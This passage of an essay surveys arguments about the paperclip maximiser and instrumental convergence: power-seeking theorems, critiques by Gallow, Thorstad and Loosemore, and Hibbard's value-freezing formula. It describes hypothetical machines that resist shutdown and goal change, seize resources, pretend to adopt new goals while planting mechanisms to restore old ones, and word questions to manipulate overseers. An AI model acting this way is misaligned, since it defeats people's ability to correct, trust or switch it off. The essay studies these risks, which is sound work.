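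The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is that a machine built by people would care only about paperclips. Bostrom separately claims that a goal like counting paperclips would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values.

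### What a paperclip maximiser would seek along the way

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would share some of the same means. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares these means to fuel, which almost every driver has to stop for, wherever they are going. Omohundro calls the tendencies to seek them "drives" and defines drives as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer could remove them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Nobody has an urge to fill in a tax return, for example, but most people do it because they would otherwise have trouble pursuing their other goals.

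Three of these tendencies matter most for the paperclip story, and each follows from the goal alone.

Making paperclips takes metal and energy, so the machine has a reason to acquire more of both whenever it would gain more paperclips than it gives up to get them. Bostrom adds that expansion takes fewer resources as technology improves. One successful launch of a self-copying spacecraft could eventually bring in resources from much of the observable universe. Expansion might not be worthwhile for a machine that lacks such technology or whose rivals already hold the resources.

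If a paperclip maximiser will make a million more paperclips by staying on and none if someone switches it off, a 1% chance of being switched off lowers its expected output by 10,000 paperclips. Even without any fear of death, it should be willing to give up almost that many to remove the risk. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess program: if being turned off means playing no chess, a program whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. A program can copy itself, however, so it need not protect any particular computer. A paperclip maximiser would also let someone destroy it if a better paperclip maximiser took over.

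The machine would resist a change of goal because, as Bostrom argued in 2003, the change would lead to fewer paperclips. He considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival for software, since a copy with the same goal would continue the work if the original were gone, while a surviving machine with a different goal would not.

People come into conflict with all three because they use land, metal and energy, can switch the machine off, and can rewrite its goal. Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". While the machine is weak, it may make the most paperclips by cooperating with people. It would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to make more without them, even though its goal had not changed. Years of good conduct by a weak machine are therefore poor evidence of how it would act if it became powerful.

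### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

One might hope to prevent this by giving the machine a little concern for people as well. Whether that works depends on the shape of the objective. Suppose that the machine has 100 units of resources to divide between paperclips (p units) and human goods such as food, homes and forests (h units). Each unit of paperclips scores 1 point and each unit of human goods scores 0.01:

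U = p + 0.01h, where p + h = 100

Moving a unit from human goods to paperclips loses 0.01 points and gains 1. This is the same for every unit, so the machine puts all 100 into paperclips. It would still do so if human goods had a weight of 0.99.

Now suppose that each further unit adds less than the one before, which a logarithm can represent:

U = ln p + 0.01 ln h

The best split is the one where an extra unit would add the same value whether it went to paperclips (p) or human goods (h). That means 1/p = 0.01/h, so h is one hundredth of p. Paperclips get about 99 units and human goods about 1.

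| Objective | Units for paperclips | Units for human goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p + 0.01h | 100 | 0 |
| p + 0.99h | 100 | 0 |
| ln p + 0.01 ln h | 99.01 | 0.99 |
| ln(1 + p) + 0.01 ln(1 + h) | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| ln p + ln h | 50 | 50 |

The fourth row shows how much a small change to the formula can matter. The plain logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a machine that uses it will always leave something for people. Adding 1 inside the logarithm removes that protection, and the human share falls by a factor of about a hundred. A designer might choose between the two formulas for mathematical convenience.

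Diminishing returns might still save people if the machine has enough resources to share. One per cent of the Earth's resources could not support the present population, but one per cent of a galaxy's would be far more than people have ever had. But people would have to survive until the machine had a galaxy's resources to divide, and "human goods" in the formula would have to mean what people mean by the term.

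The all-paperclips result is an instance of a general fact about linear problems. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for MIRI, cites the theorem that a linear objective under linear constraints reaches its maximum at a corner of the space of possibilities. Soares argues that the best solutions to other kinds of goal also tend to lie at the edges, and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

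His example is a 2001 proposal by Hibbard, who later accepted that it was flawed. A simple system would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and a more powerful one would then act to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. So far, almost everything human-shaped that has looked happy has been about two metres tall and has mattered morally. But the objective only counts happy-looking objects, so the machine would score highest by making huge numbers of tiny, easily made mechanical dolls. If the designers insist on real people, the machine can drug those people, and if the designers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Soares concludes that such patches block particular routes while the machine keeps searching for others.

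Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the point about omissions into a theorem. In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another. A robot receives an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it keeps improving the world by that objective as far as it can. They prove two main results:

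- If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower it a little more, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective does mention, and score higher.
- Name any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push people below it, as long as at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and as long as moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

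That last condition holds, for instance, when utility and resource use each add up across attributes and each extra unit of resources put into an attribute adds less utility than the one before. Diminishing returns in what people want therefore do not protect them from a robot whose objective leaves out some of those wants. In the logarithmic example above, human goods kept a share because the machine's objective included them.

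The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. A system told only about revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that optimising such an objective makes people better off at first but eventually makes them worse off. Good early results would therefore be weak evidence that the designers had left out nothing important.

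The theorem assumes that the objective is incomplete and that the robot pursues it to the limit. The first of the two results does not always imply a bad outcome, because an attribute's minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that two changes to the model can help. If the robot leaves the unmentioned attributes as they are, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain for people. People can also keep revising the objective as the world changes, which works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to react. But a paperclip maximiser has a reason to stop people from revising its objective.

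A machine that doesn't care about people might still take their resources, even when there is plenty of matter and energy elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests this with a model in which the universe consists of separate regions. Suppose that the value the machine puts on the human region can vary by at most Δu, whatever happens there. If taking resources from that region yields at least as many resources as it uses, and lets the machine gain more than Δu elsewhere, every optimal plan includes taking them. This holds however many resources exist elsewhere, unless the machine has no use for more. Trading with people is worthwhile to the machine only while it yields more than seizing what they have.

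In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the machine scores points for bits set to 1. It can burn a bit for energy and use that energy to flip a 0 to a 1. If the machine gives the human region no weight, it burns all or nearly all of the bits there for almost any starting position. If it gives the region weight, it sets as many bits as it can to 1 and burns the rest, which is no better for inhabitants who liked the pattern as it was. The score in this example is linear, so an extreme result is unsurprising. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real machine could maximise expected utility exactly, but they expect a powerful machine that came close to behave the same way if it could work out how.

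### Whether a fixed number of paperclips would be safe

Bostrom argues that even a limited goal, such as "to make 32 paperclips", could lead a machine to acquire resources without limit. After making the paperclips, the machine could keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Every check would make success slightly more certain, and more resources would allow more checks.

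The argument works only if the machine has no better use for the resources, a condition that Bostrom states but many retellings omit. Suppose success is worth 1 point, the machine starts out 99% sure of it, and each check uses one unit of resources and halves the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.005 points, the second 0.0025, and so on. The gain never reaches zero, so a machine with no other goal never stops. But if leaving a unit of resources alone is worth even 0.0001 points, the machine stops after six checks, because the seventh would add only about 0.00008.

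A tiny weight works here because a bounded goal offers only a limited gain. With 32 paperclips, at most one point is at stake, and most of it is secure early on. A weight of 0.99 did nothing in the linear example because the number of paperclips was unlimited, so there was always another full point to gain.

But the small penalty has to cover everything that people want left alone. If the designers penalise the machine only for using electricity, it may save electricity by doing something else that they forgot to penalise, which is the omitted-attributes problem again. The time limit also matters, because a machine that must ensure that 32 paperclips exist forever has a reason to guard them forever. By contrast, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would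 delay the milk.

Another proposal is to have the machine *satisfice*, or accept any plan that scores above some threshold, instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because building a second machine that is a powerful maximiser would also clear the threshold, so a satisficer could choose that plan.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The paperclip argument concerns one goal, while the instrumental convergence thesis is about a wide range of goals. The best-known attempt to prove something of that kind is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, the models of states, actions and rewards described earlier, and define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

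POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward obtainable from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control which state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

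In the simplest cases, power depends on how many final states an agent can choose from. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. If it can choose between two final states, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three, its power is 3/4.

The main theorem is about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Suppose a machine can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or go to any of three rooms and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, a machine that maximises its long-run average reward goes to a room. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the ways of shuffling its rewards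 among the states, and for more than half in cases such as this one. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies at once reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Surviving therefore tends to be optimal even for reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

The theorem proves less than many readers infer from the paper's title, because it covers only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues write that it does not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. They also write that they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends some of the results to behaviour that is close to optimal.

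Even within the model, more power isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three final states and another leads to only two of those three. The first route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second is optimal two thirds of the time, because the first is a detour unless the best state is the one that only it can reach.

The theorem also counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, but designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. They could look for a reward function that makes shutdown optimal when somebody asks for it. Turner and colleagues accept this point and reply that such reward functions may be hard to specify, though their theorem cannot show how hard.

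### Useful to have, worth pursuing, worth a catastrophe

Several philosophers think it is too quick to infer what an agent would do from what would help it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on its drawbacks and on the alternatives.

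Gallow examines what instrumental rationality implies by itself by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that Sia would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. He concludes that these results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

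His result on survival seems to conflict with the theorem about shutdown, partly because the two use different models. In the Pac-Man example, death leads to one final state, while Sia's desires concern whole ways the world could be, including many in which she no longer exists. If her preferences among those worlds are also random, dying does not reduce what she can care about to a single outcome.

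Gallow's objection is effective against the claim that almost any goal leads to resource-seeking, but it does not refute the paperclip argument, because the paperclip maximiser's desires are not random. It wants paperclips, so it counts each one it fails to make as a loss, and we can work out roughly which actions serve its goal. Gallow also mentions, but sets aside, the idea that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether the task has a natural limit.

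Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related difficulty that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. By definition, an action promotes a maximiser's goal if it raises the expected score. A defender of the argument has to give a different account for agents that are not maximisers.

In a more recent critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that the argument tends to conflate: that certain things would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that neither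 the informal arguments nor the power-seeking theorems establish the third claim, which the prediction of catastrophe depends on.

This is a strong objection to forecasts about AI systems in general. It does not show that a paperclip maximiser would hold back, because the thought experiment gives the machine none of the other values that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank. The disagreement is about how likely anyone is to build such a machine. Thorstad notes that a system could be misaligned by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be catastrophically dangerous, it would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm.

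Suppose a machine counts the disempowerment of humanity as being as bad as the loss of a trillion paperclips. If it counts every paperclip equally and seizing control would yield two trillion more, it seizes control. Raising the penalty only raises the scale at which this happens, so no fixed penalty is safe if the machine can keep expanding. A large enough penalty can deter the machine at any scale if the total value of paperclips levels off as their number grows, or if only a limited number count.

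Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. They suggest that AI systems might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. By the same calculation, a modest concern for others can restrain an agent with many goals and diminishing returns, but may have no effect on an agent with a linear goal. States also have a reason for restraint that has little to do with concern, because their rivals can hit back.

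### Whether the machine would keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a separate criticism of the claim that a machine would protect its goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means that goal requires. But once a machine gives up paperclips for thumbtacks, it no longer has the paperclip goal, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. They conclude that the change was not instrumentally irrational.

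A defender can reply that changing the goal is an action, which a maximiser evaluates beforehand by the goal it still has. This reply works only for an agent that ranks whole futures by its present utility function. An agent might instead pursue whatever goals it has at each moment without planning to keep them, so the timing problem remains a good objection to the broader claim that any rational agent would guard its goals. Gallow, also a critic, disagrees, since one of the three tendencies he finds is a tendency to preserve desires.

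Even a maximiser would sometimes change its goal deliberately. Bostrom lists several reasons, such as winning the trust of others or saving the resources needed to store a complicated goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the trust motive with a story about a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence. Its programmers are frightened and may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

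A machine will change its own goal only if the change looks worthwhile by the old goal. Usually this means that the machine cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly see its goal. The machine would rather pretend to change, keep its old goal and betray people later. Miller and colleagues also expect some machines to plant hidden mechanisms that would restore the old goal after a while. The machine would change its goal honestly only if people could inspect it well enough to make cheating too risky.

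The story conflicts with a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. A more intelligent machine would see more advantage in changing its goal, so intelligence and goals would not vary independently. Miller and colleagues accept a weaker version, that nearly every combination is possible in some environment. They also say their analysis does not weaken the case for worrying about AI. A machine that becomes by far the most powerful agent has little need for anyone's trust and would probably keep its original goal. Cooperating with a machine that has already changed its goal could still mean losing a great deal. By the end of their story, paperclips have only a small share of the machine's utility function, but the resources it uses to make them could have given trillions of people long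 and happy lives.

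## The case that an intelligent machine would recognise the mistake

In both thought experiments, a machine clever enough to overpower everyone carries out a plan that almost anybody would call insane. Richard Loosemore, then a researcher at Wells College in New York State, argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that a machine could not be that clever and still carry out such a plan.

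Loosemore's main target is a machine much like Muehlhauser and Helm's. In an FAQ for MIRI, Muehlhauser described a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness. It might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a utopia for people as they are. Loosemore argues that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent for having the same idea. Hibbard made a similar complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine that learns to recognise smiles and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He objected that the scenario assumes a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

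### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore starts from the premise that a superintelligent machine would understand the limits of its own reasoning at least as well as its makers do. Any reasoner with limited time and information makes mistakes. Its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it happened to stop.

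Suppose the machine's reasoning leads it to the jars, and its programmers object. They remind it that it can make errors, and that a design fault that sets it against their intentions is a perfect example of one. For the story to continue, the machine has to reply that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls this built-in refusal to reconsider the *doctrine of logical infallibility*. A machine with this doctrine can still attach a probability to each conclusion, but once it has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt the reasoning behind it. Loosemore thinks the Golem Genie's literalness is the same doctrine.

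The machine would therefore know it is fallible but be compelled to act as if it were not. Loosemore stresses that this is a fault of logic, whatever the machine's values are. His argument does not need the machine to share human morals, an assumption that defenders of the thought experiments often accuse their critics of making.

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), a longer version of the essay, adds that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the jars has probably ignored inconvenient evidence many times before, and it is hard to see how such a machine could have become superintelligent. Loosemore also expects engineers to ask any machine that came close to human intelligence to help redesign itself. He expects that the machine would then report the contradiction and recommend removing it to keep itself stable.

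Loosemore thinks people find the disasters plausible because they picture only one kind of AI, which he calls *Canonical Logical AI*. It stores facts and goals as explicit statements and calculates which action has the highest expected utility. His alternative is *swarm relaxation*, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The goals in such a system depend on a lot of context, so no single statement can make the whole system go wrong. A plan to put people in jars would conflict with thousands of things the system knew about people. Loosemore notes that nobody has built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion human beings alive when he wrote were all swarm relaxation systems.

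### Whose mistake it would be

A reader commenting on Loosemore's 2015 essay gave the usual reply. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise benevolence, which their code defines by a formula, B001. The machine becomes superintelligent and realises that people would have preferred a different formula, B002. The reader asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would switch to B002. Loosemore answered that this merely repeated the position he had set out to refute.

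Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed up the reply in the title of his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Programmers have to write the machine's goal while they understand human values imperfectly, and that goal keeps directing the machine even after it understands those values better than they do. Telling the machine to adopt the right values once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to write that instruction in code too. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this with evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not feel obliged to serve that purpose or conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

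A small calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose that helping people as they are scores 60, both by the objective the programmers wrote and by the one they meant. Rewiring people scores 100 by the written objective. If the programmers meant something else, rewiring scores −1,000 by what they meant. The machine assigns some probability to their having meant something else:

| Probability that the programmers meant something else | Score for rewiring, if the machine pursues the written objective | Score for rewiring, if it pursues what they meant |
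| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 3% | 100 | 67 |
| 10% | 100 | −10 |
| 100% | 100 | −1,000 |

A machine that pursues what its programmers meant leaves people alone once its doubt exceeds about 3.6%, because rewiring them then scores less than 60. Loosemore is right about this machine, which would need something like a doctrine of infallibility to rewire them anyway. But a machine that pursues the written objective goes ahead even when it is certain that its programmers made a mistake and agrees with them about every other fact, because the mistake does not lower its score.

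Loosemore counts a faulty goal among the errors that a good reasoner would want to correct. Bensinger and Yudkowsky consider it an error only by the programmers' standard. Their view also weakens the argument that a machine with such a fault would have failed before it became powerful. A machine that ignored evidence about steel would build bad bridges and might never become powerful, but one with a strange goal need not ignore any evidence and could predict people's objections perfectly. In Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, the machine appears to work well throughout its development and causes a catastrophe only after it becomes smarter than its programmers.

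Loosemore can reply that engineers are free to build a machine that pursues what they meant. He proposes "checking code", which would compare each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore objects that a machine that has to check before it acts would ask the programmers before rewiring them. He says Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other directive, and that no designer has to build a machine that way.

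This is a good answer, because requiring the machine to ask first is different from telling it to collect as much approval as possible. But the designers must still decide what counts as acting. Asking a question is also an action, and as the disease problem showed, wording alone can reverse people's preferences, so a machine could obey the rule and still word its questions to get the answer that served its goal.

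### If knowledge could change the goal

The calculation assumes a machine whose objective stays separate from what it knows. Loosemore's swarm systems do not separate the two, so learning more about what people mean by benevolence could change what the system pursues. The reply does not show that such a system is impossible, but it is unclear whether the changes would be improvements.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an intelligent machine would recognise the mistake. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that AIs will eventually be able to rewrite themselves and will probably do so. But they argue that an AI will correct what it regards as flaws by the standards it has at the time. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder,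 and may well become more dangerous. They add that reflection can also remove good traits an AI already has. An AI with something like human curiosity might decide that a cold calculation of the value of information was more efficient, and replace its curiosity with that.

Loosemore's seven billion examples also count partly against him. He argues that a logical system with a contradiction at its core would break down, but people live with contradictions. Many make the inconsistent pair of choices in the Allais problem, and plenty of people do things they sincerely believe are wrong. If swarm minds can tolerate this much inconsistency, one of them could also know that a plan betrays everyone's intentions and still carry it out.

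### Whether the desire machine would see the contradiction in its own plan

Muehlhauser and Helm's machine is good at finding contradictions in people, but its own plan also looks contradictory, because it would satisfy people's desires by removing those desires.

The machine's score counts only the desires that people end up with, so by that measure there is no contradiction in changing people against their will. Most people would strongly object beforehand, but the operation removes their desire to be left alone along with the others. The machine resolves contradictions in people only because they lower its score, so it has no reason to correct a mismatch between its objective and its makers' intentions, which does not lower the score.

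To find contradictions in human wishes, a machine of the kind Loosemore prefers would have to understand a great deal about wanting, including that hardly anyone regards losing a wish as having it granted. If that understanding also shaped its goals, it would probably reject the plan early on.

His point about fallibility also applies to some extent to the original machine, because its score depends on what people desire, and it could be wrong about that. The person whose wishes about the villa, the bungalow and the tent seemed contradictory may have been thinking of a summer holiday when they chose the tent over the villa, and of where to live the rest of the year when they made their other choices. If so, their wishes were never circular. A machine that took seriously the possibility of its own error would ask about this before operating on anyone's brain. But asking protects only people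 the machine has misunderstood, so someone whose desires are consistent but hard to satisfy would still be at risk even if the machine understood them correctly.

The argument has least force against the paperclip maximiser, which self-doubt would only lead to count its paperclips again.

### What language models changed

Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and then on how to answer requests. They store no list of explicit goal statements, so in this respect they resemble Loosemore's swarm systems more than his logical ones. They are also good at working out what people mean. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) gives the example of a child who asks where the farm is that the family dog went to. The model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

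Barnett argues that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He says they expected trouble with two separate tasks: writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting a machine to care about that function. He does not accuse them of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. To show what they expected, he cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. By 2023, people could ask OpenAI's model GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett thinks this is substantial progress on the first task but leaves the second unsolved.

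In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences rather than into its model of the world. Bensinger added that a programmer could write a few lines of code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, but nobody would think this solved much of the problem. Other participants objected that the person on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

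Barnett seems at least partly right about the history. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people at general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Because AI came to understand language earlier than that, designers can at least try to use this ability in building a safe machine, which they would otherwise have had little chance to do.

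Yudkowsky sees limited use for it. He would want a powerful AI to have values such as accepting correction and keeping its effects on the world small. He argues that people do not have these values, so a model cannot learn them by imitating human conduct. One participant replied that people write about such ideas often enough for a model to learn them.

### Whether understanding governs conduct

Another participant in the 2023 discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that a model might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

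Some of the best evidence on this comes from the history of language models. *Alignment is proven tractable* recalls that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, even though InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. GPT-3 presumably knew more, but it did less of what people wanted. This supports Bensinger's claim that knowledge does not supply the motive. It also shows that a modest amount of further training can supply something that works like a motive, at least in ordinary use.

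*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) looks for the same gap inside the models, using messages whose literal content differs from what the sender is trying to accomplish. The researchers could detect the sender's intent in the internal activity of all six models tested, but three of the six did not act on it by default. When the researchers strengthened a pattern of activity closely tied to the intent, a model acted on the intent as well as it did when explicitly told to. The gap may partly reflect how readily different models volunteer feedback, and misjudging a message is very different from rewriting a person's wants. Still, the experiment found that real systems can register what someone intends without acting on it. It also found that this understanding could be used to guide behaviour, as Barnett's side would hope.

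*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a position close to Loosemore's. It argues that language models learn knowledge and values together from human writing, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. It says that a very intelligent model asked to improve a paperclip factory might propose new molecular techniques, but that there is zero probability it would suggest using human flesh as raw material. That is probably about right for a model giving advice in its usual manner, but it is too strong as a claim about what such models could become. *Alignment is proven tractable* describes a model that became broadly misaligned after narrow training to write insecure code. The model's values seem to have been connected with one another, as the first paper would predict, but a little training changed them without removing its knowledge of what people want.

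Loosemore's checking code also has a modern counterpart in models that ask what a user wants before they act. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether models can detect a mismatch between their understanding of a task and the user's, and ask questions that reveal the user's real aim. A model that asks good questions has some of the doubt that Loosemore expected of an intelligent machine, but it may not accept an unwelcome answer.

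Several researchers have become more confident that a machine's understanding will guide how it behaves. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) that models keep turning out nice, if somewhat naive, as developers apply more optimisation pressure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on the problem. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, warns that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

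Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same models. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they point out that chatbots have fed users' delusions even though they say, when asked, that doing so is harmful. They admit that a model might lose track of what it knows during a very long conversation, in which case the problem would be memory more than motive. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they also warn against inferring that an AI is 95% nice because it acts nicely 95% of the time.

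Vojta Kovarik, who took part in the 2023 discussion, frames the disagreement more usefully. He accepts that present models care about people's preferences, but asks how robustly. To be robust, that caring would have to extend correctly to new situations, not turn into a pursuit of approval, and survive much stronger optimisation. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into dropping their restraints, without relying on separate filters. According to *Alignment is proven tractable*, such tricks still worked easily in 2026.

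## The case for judging outcomes by what people want now

The machine in Muehlhauser and Helm's argument rewrites human desires because its score depends on the desires people have afterwards. In response, Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) proposes scoring every possible future by the values people hold when the machine is switched on. Making people easier to please would not raise the machine's score, so nobody has to rely on it to recognise that doing so would be a mistake.

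### Hibbard's change to the formula

Hibbard splits the work between two systems. The first only learns, watching people interact with many safe AI assistants of roughly human ability and building a model of the world that includes each person's values. He expects this to work better than asking people to write their values down, just as translation programs that learn from examples have outperformed those built on linguists' rules. The second system uses the finished model to choose actions.

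To find out how good a possible future is, the second system asks the simulated people in the model to rate it from 0 to 1. Let z₀ stand for the history of the world up to the moment the machine starts acting, and z′ for a longer history that might follow. The obvious score for a person d is:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))

Here h_d(z′) is what happens to d in that future, and u_d(z′) is the set of values d has by the end of it. The machine can raise this score by improving what happens to d or by changing d's values. Hibbard replaces it with:

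u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′))

The values now come from z₀, which is already in the past, so the machine can raise the score only through what happens to d. In practice, the simulated person, as they were at the start, explores a simulation of the later world and rates it. With made-up numbers, the would-be novelist from the earlier example looks like this:

| What the machine does | Rating by the person's later values | Rating by their starting values |
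| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps them write novels | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Makes them want to lie on the ground | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A machine could also raise the average by creating new people who are easily pleased. Suppose 100 people rate their lives at 0.6. If the machine adds 900 people who rate everything at 1, the average rises to 0.96. Hibbard prevents this by having the designers list the people alive at the start, a set he calls D₀, and counting only them. The average then stays at 0.6, or falls if the newcomers use resources that the original 100 needed. The full formula is:

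U(z′) = (1/|D₀|) × Σ f(u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′))), summed over every person d in D₀

The function f rises steeply at first and then flattens, so improving a bad life counts for more than improving a good one by the same amount.

In theory, the formula also deals with circular preferences. Someone who has to give the villa, the bungalow and the tent one number each cannot rank them in a circle. But the numbers may depend on how the simulation presents each option, as the disease problem suggests. Hibbard also admits that human values do not meet the conditions for a utility function, and that picturing a future is different from living in it.

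A machine with this objective would have a strong reason not to turn people into paperclips, since almost everyone rates human extinction close to 0. Hibbard concludes that it would take no action that causes extinction or that a large majority abhors. That conclusion depends on the machine modelling people accurately, and he offers no proof that the design avoids every unintended behaviour.

Because the list is fixed, people born later count only if somebody on it cares about them, and nobody's change of mind counts at all. Hibbard thinks the machine should update the list and the values from time to time, but he sees risks in that too. If the machine judges its plans by the present values, it has a reason to prevent the update, just as a paperclip maximiser has a reason to protect its goal. If it plans for the score it will have after the update, it again has a reason to change people's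 values. In his later book, Hibbard proposes giving the machine a model of itself to avoid conflicts between its utility function and the rule that defines it.

### What people would have said without the machine

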